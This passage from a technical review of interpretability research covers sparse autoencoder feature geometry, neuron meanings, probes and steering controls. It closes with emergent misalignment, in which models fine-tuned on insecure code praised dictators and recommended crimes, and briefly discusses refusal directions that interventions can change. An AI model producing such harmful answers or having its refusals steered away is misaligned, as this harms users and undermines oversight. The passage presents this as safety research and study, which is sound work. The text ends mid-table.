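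### How an SAE can create the overlap it measures

An SAE is trained to use few features at a time, which can make features look more alike than they are in the model. Suppose a model represents computer code, loops and comments with perpendicular unit vectors c, l and m. A loop in a program produces the activation c + l, and a comment produces c + m.

An SAE could learn the three directions separately, but it would then need two active entries for every loop and every comment. If it learns (c + l)/√2 and (c + m)/√2 instead, it needs only one. The reconstruction is equally good, and the total strength in use falls from 2 to 1.41. The cosine between the learned "loop" and "comment" entries is

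(c + l)·(c + m) / 2 = 1/2

although l and m are perpendicular in the model. The "loop" entry also has a cosine of 0.71 with a separate entry for code in general, and that entry may now stay silent on loops, a problem known as feature absorption.

This process would produce something like the code lobe. Every code feature would contain a share of the general code direction, so they would all point partly the same way, and they would tend to occur in the same documents. The contrast directions for values had a similar problem, because they all contained the difference between opinionated and neutral text. It is unclear how much of the structure that Li and colleagues found arises this way.

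In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) studied when an SAE can recover a model's true features. They treat each activation as a sum of a few features with non-negative strengths. For example, the activation for a sentence whose missing word is "burglary" might combine "muddy footprint" and "broken window". Their training method adjusts a threshold for each entry to control how often it is active, and they prove that it recovers all the features if the data have this structure and meet certain other conditions.

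No method could separate two features that always appear together in the same proportion. If "footprint" (v₁) and "window" (v₂) always have the same strength h, the data contain only h(v₁ + v₂), which can be divided in two in infinitely many ways. When the features sometimes appear separately, the data provide some evidence of how to divide the sum, but an SAE's sparsity penalty still favours combining them into one entry. An SAE is therefore least likely to get the angle right between the most strongly associated features.

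An SAE can also split one concept, such as "dog", into several features for different breeds, which tend to be close to one another. Training a larger dictionary can therefore by itself raise the count of closely associated pairs.

Even two SAEs of the same size can learn noticeably different features if training starts from different random seeds. This can happen with TopK, a common type that keeps a fixed number of entries active. Chen and colleagues' method gave more consistent features than TopK in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They also cite evidence that groups of SAE features remain stable across training runs. If so, broad lobes are more trustworthy than the angle between any particular pair of features.

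### Curves cut into pieces

Some concepts, such as the months of the year, lie along a curve rather than a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) asked how SAEs represent such concepts. They first found smooth curves and surfaces for concepts including age, temperature, days and colours in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Gradually moving an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" examples gradually changed the model's predictions, so the shapes affect its output.

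An SAE can represent a circle with a few entries that span the circle's plane and are all involved at every point on the circle. The researchers call this capture. The SAE can instead give each stretch of the circle its own entry, which they call tiling. In practice, they found a mixture they call dilution, in which many redundant entries respond to overlapping parts of the same curve.

One synthetic test used mixtures of known curves in a 128-dimensional space to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 512 entries. The SAEs captured the curves best when about four entries were active at a time, the same as the number of curves in each mixture. With fewer active entries, the SAEs broke the curves into pieces and shared entries among unrelated curves, and with more, they diluted the curves.

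Tiling can give two entries a high cosine even though they are rarely active together. If each month had its own entry, pointing to that month's place on the circle, the entries for January and February would have a high cosine. But a token that means January does not mean February, so the two entries would rarely be active on the same token, and their association counted token by token would be negative. Counted over blocks of 256 tokens, it would be positive, because passages that mention January often mention February.

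Bhalla and colleagues show that similarity between directions may not be enough to find such groups. They fitted a statistical model from the physics of magnets to the features' on–off patterns. It gives each pair of features a positive coupling if they tend to be active together and a negative one if they tend to exclude each other. The couplings recovered the original curves in the synthetic data and revealed both known and new curves in the language model.

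The researchers also prove that an idealised SAE can capture a curve if, among other conditions, every cosine between dictionary entries is smaller than 1/(2k − 1), where k is the number of dimensions the curve needs. For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3, so the guarantee does not cover a dictionary with strongly overlapping entries, such as "loop" and "comment" above.

This work means that two nearby SAE features in a map like that of Li and colleagues may be two associated concepts or two pieces of one concept that the SAE has divided.

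### Overlap between features that look unrelated

The evidence so far is about related features that lie close together. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for close features that seem unrelated. They used two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, with SAEs of 32,768 features for the main components of every layer.

To measure how similar the features were in meaning, they had GPT-4o-mini write a short description of each feature and converted the descriptions into vectors with a text-embedding model. They grouped features with similar descriptions and paired each target feature only with features from other groups. They repeated this with four cut-offs for similarity, from 0.40 down to 0.15, to check that the results did not depend on how strictly they defined "unrelated".

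The target features numbered 180 in Pythia-70M and 480 in GPT-2 Small, each with about 15 partners. The partners came from five bands of overlap, measured by the cosine between feature directions: 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.3, 0.3 to 0.4, and above 0.4. In one layer of Pythia-70M, 14.5% of all feature pairs had a cosine above 0.1, compared with about 1% expected for random directions in that model's 512 dimensions.

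The researchers then steered along the partner's direction to see how this affected the target. They used unfinished sentences that the target feature's words would complete, such as "After a long flight, we finally arrived in" for a feature about places. They scored each prediction by multiplying the probability of each possible next token by its similarity to the closest of the target's top tokens, then adding up the results. They measured the effect of steering as the percentage change in this score.

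In both models, the effect grew with the overlap. Two regressions tested whether leftover similarity of meaning could explain this, and both controlled for that similarity and for layer type. One predicted the score after steering and also controlled for the score before steering. The other predicted the change in the score. Overlap still predicted the effect in both.

Part of this result follows from geometry, because a push along one direction always shifts the reading along any direction that overlaps with it. The experiment also shows that the later layers do not cancel this shift. They might still cancel ordinary interference, which is much weaker than steering. Elhage and colleagues suggested that a network's nonlinear steps could cancel such interference.

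The scoring also hides the sign of the association. For each sentence, Gong and colleagues tried steering strengths from −20 to 20 and kept the one that raised the target's score the most. A negative strength, which steers away from the partner feature, could therefore count as a success for the partner. Choosing the best strength inflates all the effects, including those of the random control features, so only the differences between bands are informative.

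Steering had less effect in GPT-2 Small than in Pythia-70M, possibly because GPT-2 Small's additional layers dampen a change made halfway through. But Gemma 2 2B has even more layers and responded more strongly than GPT-2 Small on the same measure.

### Steering along gradients instead

The researchers also tried steering along a gradient instead of the SAE direction. They took the text that most activated a partner feature and calculated the gradient linking its top token to each neuron in the layer. The effects were about ten times larger but no longer depended much on the overlap. The target feature's own gradient worked less well than the gradients of its supposedly unrelated partners.

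A gradient isn't an SAE direction, so there is no reason to expect the cosine between two SAE directions to predict the effect of pushing along the gradient. The flat result is therefore compatible with the first experiment. The overlap predicts the effect of pushing along the SAE's own directions, but it may not predict much when the same content influences the model in another way. Gong and colleagues suggest that SAE features are partly arbitrary, which would also limit what the overlap can predict.

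The weak effect of the target's own gradient is harder to explain. If steering with an unrelated feature raises "London" more than steering with a feature about places does, the method is probably changing something less specific than either feature. The larger effects are therefore poor evidence of interference between particular pairs.

### How unrelated are the pairs?

Many of the unlikely pairs seemed to recur across models. Gong and colleagues collected 459,229 pairs that had an overlap above 0.4, a similarity of meaning below 0.2 and a counterpart in the other small model. The criterion for a counterpart was loose, requiring only a similarity above 0.5. A single dictionary has over 500 million possible pairs, so some loose matches will occur by chance, and the large number alone is not evidence that the models share a structure.

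Gong and colleagues asked two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5-mini, to look for less obvious relations in these pairs, such as cause and effect or belonging to the same kind of story. At least one model found a plausible relation in 27.7% of the pairs. Neither found one between "Beethoven" and expressions of frustration, though the researchers suggest a link through his deafness.

The 27.7% figure is hard to interpret alone, because a model asked to find a connection may find one between almost any two things. For comparison, the researchers matched 3,800 of the pairs with other pairs whose descriptions were equally dissimilar but whose directions overlapped much less, and asked GPT-5-mini which pair in each match was more related. It chose the pair with more overlap 64.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

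If GPT-5-mini always recognised a real relation and guessed when there was none, and if the comparison pairs were all unrelated, a share p of the overlapping pairs would have a real relation, where

p + (1 − p)/2 = 0.643

This gives p ≈ 0.29, close to the 27.7%. On these assumptions, about 70% of the pairs have no relation that a language model can detect from the descriptions. The result also shows that the descriptions miss some relations, so the regressions did not fully control for meaning.

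### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

In late 2026, several researchers used evidence from neurons, rather than SAE features, to challenge the idea that networks store unrelated concepts together. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes an alternative to superposition called "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new meanings from old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

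Cammarata also retrained the image model InceptionV1 at sizes spanning a 300-fold range. He reports that neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car. If crowding forced unrelated things into the same neuron, the small versions should instead have had the strangest mixtures.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. This figure is not directly comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that his 2023 project could interpret, because that project studied GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he has since re-examined 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL and found one main meaning in about 70% of them. Because the model is the same as in 2023, the increase from 1.7% must come from better tools or a different standard. Cammarata says that the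 share depends on what counts as one thing and on how many of a neuron's weak responses one includes.

Those weak responses are graded associations. The essay describes a neuron for the Titanic that also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Counting these weak responses along with the strong ones adds several related meanings to the neuron's main one.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to test how much the weak responses matter. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. The researchers also grouped each neuron's important activations by their role in the network. Most neurons had a single role or one that greatly outweighed the others, but some had several unrelated meanings.

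In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, the Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute instead of what activates them. A neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, as they explain in Part 2. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the apostle.

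It is debatable whether "John" is one concept, because the tool and the apostle share only a name. But the example suggests another explanation for some of Gong and colleagues' pairs. Features for password cracking and for the Gospels would have unrelated descriptions but could both promote the same next word. Steering along one would then raise a word associated with the other, and the experiment measured next-word predictions. A description based on the texts that activate a feature can omit the word it promotes, as the automated description of the "John" neuron does.

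According to Hindustan Times, Neel Nanda cautions that understanding some of a neuron's behavior does not guarantee a complete picture. Neurons also work in combination, so a neuron for pointed objects could mean something quite different when it is active together with one for socks.

The neuron studies and the SAE studies can both be right, because they measure different things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can have several meanings without superposition if the network's features are perpendicular but don't line up with its neurons. Conversely, neurons can have one meaning each while the directions they write overlap.

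GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons of this kind in each layer, and they write into a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, 3,072 vectors can't all be perpendicular in 768 dimensions. For n vectors in d dimensions, the average squared cosine between pairs is at least

(n/d − 1) / (n − 1) = 3 / 3,071 ≈ 0.001

which corresponds to a typical cosine of at least 0.03. Clean neurons would therefore not remove interference between features. They would, however, make it possible to study the overlaps without an SAE. Comparing the neurons' fixed vectors with how often they are active together would avoid the errors that come from merging and splitting.

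## What probes and steering can establish about an association

The strongest objection to the steering results on semantic scales is that a close match between cosine and spillover, such as the one Kozlowski and Boutyline found, may follow from geometry alone. If a model computes softness from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, pushing the activation along any other axis must change the result in proportion to the cosine between that axis and the vector of weights.

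### Why spillover follows the cosine

Suppose the later layers multiply each number in the activation h by a weight and add up the products to get a softness score. Call the list of weights r, the reading direction. Now push the activation a distance α along the beautiful–ugly axis a, which has length 1. As in the two-dimensional example, the score changes by the dot product of the push with r:

r·(h + αa) − r·h = α(r·a) = α‖r‖ cos(r, a)

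If r points in the same direction as the measured soft–hard axis b, the change is proportional to the cosine between a and b. A meaningless direction with the same cosine to b would therefore have the same effect.

At a model's last layer the relation is exact. The model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its final activation λ with a vector γ for that word. From this, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, derive the log-odds between two words:

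log( P(soft) / P(hard) ) = λ·(γ(soft) − γ(hard))

Pushing λ by αa therefore changes the log-odds by exactly α times the dot product of a and γ(soft) − γ(hard). In earlier layers the relation is only approximate, and the best choice of r is the gradient of the softness score, which can differ from word to word. The approximation works best when the push is small, unlike in the semantic-scale experiments, where it was a third of the activation's length.

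However, the geometry doesn't guarantee that r points along b. The model could read softness from a quite different direction, and then the cosine between a and b would not predict the spillover. The positive result therefore shows that the later layers read softness at least roughly along the measured axis, which a probe could not show.

It is hard to tell how closely the spillover matches the cosines. For each scale, the experiment pushed along 31 other axes, so it shows only that r and b overlap with those axes in similar proportions. Those axes also share a few strong components, especially evaluation. If a model rated "soft" and "hard" only by which is more favourable, its spillover would still correlate with the cosines. Removing the evaluation component from every axis and repeating the comparison would show how much of the match remains.

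### Three controls

Two features could also be associated in a stronger sense if the model used one to infer the other, just as a person who hears that a sofa is beautiful might guess that it is soft. Three controls could help distinguish such inference from simple overlap.

The most direct is to remove the overlap before pushing:

a′ = a − (a·b)b

where b also has length 1. If the model reads softness along b, a push along a′ leaves the softness score unchanged, and any remaining spillover must have another source. One possible source is an error in b. Suppose that a has a cosine of 0.3 with both b and the true reading direction r, but that b and r have a cosine of only 0.5 with each other. The spillover from a′ is then proportional to

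0.3 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

so half of it remains, although the model infers nothing about softness from beauty. Removing the gradient direction instead of b would give a cleaner test.

Several studies have done something close to this. Park and colleagues steered at the last layer with vectors they had constructed to leave other concepts unchanged, and those concepts stayed nearly constant. Pan and colleagues corrected for overlap, which made steering towards a value more selective. Sun and colleagues' valence and arousal axes had no overlap to remove, but steering valence in either direction still raised arousal. A weighted sum cannot produce a rise in both directions.

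Another control is to push along random directions that have the same cosine with b as the real axis does. For a cosine of 0.3, such a direction is

c = 0.3b + 0.954n

where n is a random direction perpendicular to b. If "beautiful" has more effect on softness than c does, its meaning may matter as well as its overlap. Ordinary random directions are a much weaker control. They barely overlap with b, so even the purely geometric explanation predicts that they will have almost no effect.

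Gong and colleagues ran the reverse of this control, using pairs of features that seemed unrelated. Overlap was enough to produce spillover without an obvious relation in meaning, which supports the geometric explanation. Testing whether meaning adds anything would require pairs with equal overlap but different degrees of relatedness. The random part should also resemble real activations, since later layers might suppress a completely artificial push, so differences between randomly paired words would be a better source for n.

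The last control compares the effect of A on B with the effect of B on A. A cosine is the same in both directions, but the raw effects need not be, because some judgements respond more strongly to any push. Dividing each spillover by the effect of steering the affected scale directly corrects for this:

(A→B) / (B→B) = (B→A) / (A→A) = cos(a, b)

Suppose that pushing towards "beautiful" raises the beauty score by 2 and the softness score by 0.3, while an equal push towards "soft" raises softness by 1 and beauty by 0.6. Dividing each score's indirect rise by its direct rise gives 0.3 for both softness (0.3/1) and beauty (0.6/2). Unequal ratios would rule out the simplest explanation, in which each scale has one direction for both pushing and reading.

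Kozlowski and Boutyline's design produces both numbers for each of the 496 pairs of scales, so this comparison would need no new experiments. But their main test pools all the spillovers into one correlation with the cosine, as does the earlier study by Kozlowski and colleagues. Cho and colleagues found a one-way effect of morality on grammar ratings, but they produced it by changing the text rather than steering.

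### Which angle is the right one?

The simplest explanation also uses b in two roles, as a direction for pushing activations and as a direction for reading them. Yao and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of object. In the earlier example of doubling the first coordinate, a push of (1, 0) becomes (2, 0), but a reading direction of (0.3, 0.954) must become (0.15, 0.954) to give the same scores. The dot product of the push and the reading direction is still 0.3, so the spillover is unchanged. If (0.3, 0.954) were instead a pushing direction, its cosine with (1, 0) would rise from 0.3 to 0.53 after the doubling.

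Spillover therefore doesn't depend on the coordinates, but the cosine that is supposed to predict it does. More precisely, the cosine depends on the inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is one of many such rules.

Park and colleagues show that training does not determine the angles between vectors at the last layer. Multiplying every word vector γ by any invertible matrix A, and every activation λ by the inverse of A's transpose, can change these angles but leaves all the dot products λ·γ the same. The model's predictions therefore stay the same, and the training objective depends only on those predictions.

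They propose using a causal inner product, which makes every pair of causally separable concepts perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other. Language and gender are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English→French and English→Russian are not, since a word can't make both changes at once. The directions for reading and pushing a concept also coincide under this inner product, which removes the difficulty that Yao and colleagues describe.

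To find such a rule, Park and colleagues assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing one concept reveals almost nothing about a separable one. Learning that a word is French, for example, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to a formula that uses the covariance matrix of the word vectors:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

This is whitening, applied to the word vectors. Suppose the vectors have a variance of 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. The directions (2, 1) and (2, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.6. After whitening, their inner product is 4/4 − 1 = 0, so they are perpendicular. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular before whitening and have a cosine of −0.6 after it.

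Other formulas also meet the conditions, because the conditions leave one number free for each dimension. Llama 2 7B, the model tested, has 4,096 of these free numbers. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing them.

### The case for and against whitened angles

Park and colleagues tested the formula on 27 concepts, including male→female, small→big and several pairs of languages. Most pairs of concepts came out nearly perpendicular, and the exceptions generally made sense, such as different forms of verbs. The ordinary dot product also worked fairly well in Llama 2, except that the direction from common to rare words overlapped heavily with many unrelated concepts. Whitening reduced this overlap considerably. In Google's Gemma 2B, only the whitened angles reflected meaning.

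Steering gives better evidence. Park and colleagues took 15 prompts that "king" would complete, such as "Long live the", and pushed the final activation along the whitened male→female direction. The odds of "queen" over "king" rose steadily, while the odds of "King" over "king" barely moved. Pushing along the French→Spanish direction changed neither.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) object that whitening makes almost everything perpendicular, whether or not the concepts are separate. They applied the whitening method from a follow-up paper by Park's group to emotion words in Gemma 2B. Words for joy should have negative values on a sadness axis, but they clustered around zero. The method also gave right angles for invented categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", and for word vectors from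 a model with random weights.

They attribute this to whitening, which spreads word vectors out as evenly as possible. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make every word vector perpendicular to every other, and any scheme of categories, even an arbitrary one, would then produce right angles. Real models have more words than dimensions (Llama 2 7B has 32,000 words and 4,096 dimensions), but in spaces that large, most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

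The objection undermines the angles as evidence more than the steering method. If random categories also come out perpendicular, a right angle between language and gender is weak evidence of how the model organises them. But the male→female push did not change capitalisation, and someone who wants to change one concept without disturbing another can use that result whatever its cause.

Whitened angles are a poor measure of graded associations because a causal inner product sets the association between separable concepts to zero by definition. "Kind" and "beautiful" are separable, since a thing can be beautiful and cruel, so their association is zero even if the two are related both in the model and in human judgment. As one would expect, Kozlowski and colleagues found that whitening weakened the match with human ratings. The causal inner product is still used, for example in *The Lattice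 Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), and it suits research on how to control concepts separately.

Park and colleagues' inner product also applies only to the last layer. They leave intermediate layers, where most steering takes place, to future work. In those layers, researchers could choose between inner products by calculating the cosines under each one and testing which set best predicts the measured spillover on scales not used to make the choice. This would compare the inner products by their predictions instead of by geometric arguments, but it would not reveal a single true angle.

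### Perpendicular directions can still interact

Even with a good inner product, a cosine of zero does not mean that two features are independent. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) shows this for directions that affect whether a model refuses a request. It proposes a stricter criterion, representational independence, which two directions meet only if intervening on one leaves the other unaffected in later layers, including through nonlinear effects. Several refusal directions met this criterion, so a model can have more than one independent way to control the same behaviour.

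Nonlinear steps make such interactions possible. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(x + y − 1), where x and y are an activation's components along two perpendicular directions. Raising x from 0 to 1 has no effect on the neuron's output if y is 0, but raises it from 0 to 1 if y is 1. The effect of one feature therefore depends on the other, even though the cosine between their directions is zero.

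Normalisation has a similar effect. Many language models rescale each activation to a standard length before each layer's calculations. If an activation has length 10 and a reading of 3 along b, pushing it 3.3 units in a direction perpendicular to both b and the activation leaves the reading at 3 but increases the length to 10.5. After rescaling, the reading along b is 5% lower than it would have been without the push. A push in the opposite direction has the same effect, so reversing the steering doesn't reverse this kind of interaction.

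### Features that a probe weights and features that a model uses

The direction a probe reads may differ from the one the model reads. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the two directions by breaking each down into SAE features. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. At layer 20, a probe from earlier research separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

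The researchers ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE at that layer first by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's weights, then by the gradient, which estimates how much a small change in the feature would shift the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. Chance would give about 2 shared features in the top 200, so the overlap is well above chance, but most of the features still differed.

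They then removed sets of 16 features from the activations and counted how often the model's answer changed.

| Features removed | Answers that changed | Relative change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by both alignment and activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

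Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's reading three times as much as removing the features high in both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. It also took away more of the activation's length (13.9%, compared with 5.7%), so the smaller effect on answers was not due to a smaller intervention.

The set in the top row explains part of the mismatch. The probe's reading is approximately

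w·h ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + …

where w is the probe's weights, dᵢ a feature's direction and fᵢ its strength. A feature with an alignment of 0.5 and a strength of 0.1 contributes 0.05 to the reading, while one with an alignment of 0.1 and a strength of 5 contributes 0.5. Ranking by alignment alone puts the less important feature first. Tiwari and colleagues therefore trained a small selection model to find the features that contribute most to the probe's reading, taking strength into account. It received no information about the model's answers, yet the features that it chose changed more answers than any other set.

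The paper's title therefore overstates its result. Removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the model depends on that direction or something that overlaps with it. But the attempt to identify the important features from angles alone failed. A list of a concept's "closest associates" ranked by cosine would have the same problem, since the top entries might rarely be active.

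The gap was also smaller in a more careful test, in which the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half. Removing the features that were high in both rankings changed 12.2% of answers, while removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe changed 8.5%. The study covers one layer of one model. The changes did not make the model more honest. Of 90 answers that changed in one sample of 800, 86 went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

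### A readable direction with no selective effect

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found a larger gap between reading and use. They asked whether models trained on both images and text use visual representations to reason about text alone. For each model, they subtracted the average representation of images from the average representation of text to get an axis v of length 1. They then removed some or all of each activation's component along that axis:

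h′ = h − α(h·v)v

With α = 1, nothing remains along v. The main comparison used two text-only tasks with 250 questions each. In the spatial task, the model reads a series of movements and says whether they lead back to the starting point. In the control task, it evaluates logical expressions made of words such as "True", "not" and "and".

In Meta's Chameleon-7B, removing the axis at layer 5 lowered accuracy on the spatial task by 27.6 percentage points and raised it on the logical task by 5.6. None of 101 random directions had as large a selective effect when removed. The researchers also rescaled the random removals to be as large as the axis removal, in case the axis mattered only because activations have large components along it. The rescaled removals had no selective effect.

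BAGEL, a model from ByteDance, has separate routes for understanding and generating images, but both routes share one language network. Zhang and colleagues built an axis for each route. The table compares Chameleon with BAGEL's understanding route, using probes that predict which task a text comes from based only on the position along the axis.

| | Chameleon-7B, layer 5 | BAGEL, understanding route, layers 21–27 |
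|---|---|---|
| Best probe accuracy along the axis | 100% | about 74% |
| Share of the component removed | 100% | 30% |
| Extra damage to the spatial task | 33.2 points | −7.3 points, not significant |

The probe found information along both axes, but only the removal in Chameleon affected the spatial task selectively. Increasing the share of BAGEL's axis removed to 50% did not make the effect selective, nor did removing up to 32 dimensions instead of one. Removing 16 dimensions harmed the logical tasks more than the spatial ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this route's spatial information is mixed with information the model needs for many other tasks. Removing the generation route's axis, by contrast, caused 16.8 points of extra damage to spatial tasks. But it also cut accuracy on school mathematics problems by 53.6 points, so its effect wasn't limited to spatial reasoning.

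The contrast shows that probe accuracy does not predict the effect of an intervention, but it is weaker evidence about spatial reasoning because the probes could tell the tasks apart by their vocabulary. A probe that used the whole activation was perfect or nearly perfect in both models. The researchers therefore trained other probes on the spatial task alone, to predict whether the movements end ahead of or behind the starting point. These were right 84% of the time in Chameleon and 83% in BAGEL, compared with 67% for always choosing the more common answer. Both models therefore contain some spatial information, though the axes were mostly poor predictors of it.

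Chameleon's accuracy on the spatial task was only 42% before the intervention and about 14% after it. The questions are yes-or-no, so a model that had lost track of the movements could still guess correctly about half the time. The intervention therefore probably affected how the model gives its answers as well as how it reasons.

### Pushing a feature and removing it

Zhang and colleagues found a direction that a model depends on but that is almost useless for probing. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing this direction at layer 8 lowered accuracy on questions about coloured objects by 75.7 points. A probe along it could tell the spatial and logical tasks apart only 54% of the time, while probes along random directions averaged 82.5%.

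Steering along the same axis at that layer changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points, whether the researchers amplified the existing component or added a fixed amount. They suggest that strengthening the signal doesn't help because the model already uses it about as fully as it can. If they had run only these tests, they would have concluded that the axis was irrelevant.

The opposite pattern also occurs. Pushing a model along Gilg and colleagues' preference direction changed its choices, but removing the direction had little effect. Pushing tests whether a model responds to a direction, while removal tests whether the model depends on it. Most of the evidence on spillover between semantic scales comes from pushing, so it does not show that a model normally relies on a word's beauty when rating its softness.

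### The evidence that each claim needs

Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate what each kind of evidence can establish. If activations at a layer predict refusal, then refusal can be read from that layer, but the layer may not produce it. If changing the activations changes refusal, then the intervention works under the conditions tested, but other mechanisms may also produce refusal, and the intervention may fail on new kinds of request. The same reasoning, together with the controls above, gives a minimum standard for claims about two features A and B.

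| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The directions for A and B overlap | A cosine, for a stated layer and inner product, that is larger than the cosines between axes built the same way from randomly paired words |
| A and B go together in what the model reads | Correlated readings on text that played no part in building the directions |
| Pushing A changes the judgement of B | A larger effect than that of random pushes of the same size |
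| Pushing A affects B by more than their overlap | An effect that survives removing B's reading direction, or that exceeds the effect of unrelated directions with the same cosine |
| The model relies on A when it judges B | A change in the judgement of B when researchers remove A from ordinary activations, but not when they make equally large removals elsewhere |
| A made the difference for one particular input | A different judgement of B when the model processes the same input again with only A changed |

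The condition "only A" in the last row is the hardest to meet, because pushing along A's direction also changes the reading of every feature that overlaps with it. For the semantic scales, the claim that the model relies on A is easier to test. Researchers could remove the beautiful–ugly component from the activation for "piano" and see whether the model still gives the same answer when asked if a piano is soft or hard.

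## Fine-tuning experiments: does training one feature strengthen its neighbours?

Steering changes a model's activations only while it runs. Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a small, specific dataset, changes its weights and can affect its answers to any question. If two features overlap, training that strengthens one might also strengthen the other. Associations between features would then partly determine what a model learns by accident.

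### From insecure code to harmful answers

In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that such models praised dictators and recommended crimes. The models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48. In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, and most of the misalignment disappeared.

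*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. In Nadaf's own fine-tuning of Qwen2.5 14B, insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time and the educational version 4.5 to 8.0%, so the educational version did not work as a control there.

### Gradient spillover

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, propose that insecure code spreads to harmful answers because the two have overlapping directions. Suppose that fine-tuning on insecure code pushes the activation h a distance α along the insecure-code direction d:

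Δh ≈ αd

The strength fⱼ of any other feature, with direction dⱼ, then changes by

Δfⱼ = dⱼ·Δh ≈ α(dⱼ·d)

They call this gradient spillover, after the gradient, which determines how training changes the model. As in the two-dimensional steering example, the side effect is proportional to the cosine between the two features, so a toxic feature with a cosine of 0.2 to the insecure-code feature gains a fifth as much as that feature does.

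The derivation assumes that training pushes activations along d, but a real gradient update pushes them in whichever direction reduces the training error fastest. If a stronger toxic feature made the insecure code harder to predict, the update would also push against that feature. The derivation also describes only activations for insecure code, whereas the harmful answers come in response to prompts such as "hey I feel bored". For the explanation to work, fine-tuning must strengthen the insecure-code feature on those prompts too.

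### How the features were chosen

To measure the overlap, Minegishi and colleagues used existing SAEs for five open models. They gave each model code samples, each followed by a request to classify the sample as insecure or secure, and recorded the SAE features at the last token. They took the 100 features whose strength correlated best with the label "insecure" as the insecure-code features, and chose 100 secure-code features in the same way. To find the toxic features, they compared texts with toxicity scores of at least 0.9 to texts with scores of at most 0.1.

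They then found each code feature's highest cosine with any toxic feature and averaged these maxima. In Google's Gemma-2 2B, the average was 0.209 for insecure code and 0.047 for secure code. The highest of 100 random cosines in that model's 2,304 dimensions would be about 0.05, so the secure-code average is no higher than chance predicts, and the insecure-code average is about four times as high.

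Averaging the maxima makes the result sensitive to features that appear on both lists, which each have a cosine of 1 with themselves. If 17 of the 100 insecure-code features were also on the toxic list, that alone would raise the average from 0.047 to 0.209. The paper does not mention removing shared features.

The meaning of the features is also unclear. The toxic ones mostly promote swear words, but many of the misaligned answers contain no swearing. For example, one fine-tuned model produced an answer about abolishing taxes and starting a cult as ruler of the world. Automated descriptions of eight insecure-code features mention file paths, user permissions and numerical values, which are common in harmless code too. Minegishi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people often discuss careless file permissions in angry or unsafe language on internet forums, and that this co-occurrence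 brings the features together.

### Do closer features mean more misalignment?

After fine-tuning, each model answered eight questions, and GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. None of the models gave misaligned answers before fine-tuning.

| Model | Cosine with toxic features: secure code | Cosine with toxic features: insecure code | Misaligned answers after secure code | Misaligned answers after insecure code |
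|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
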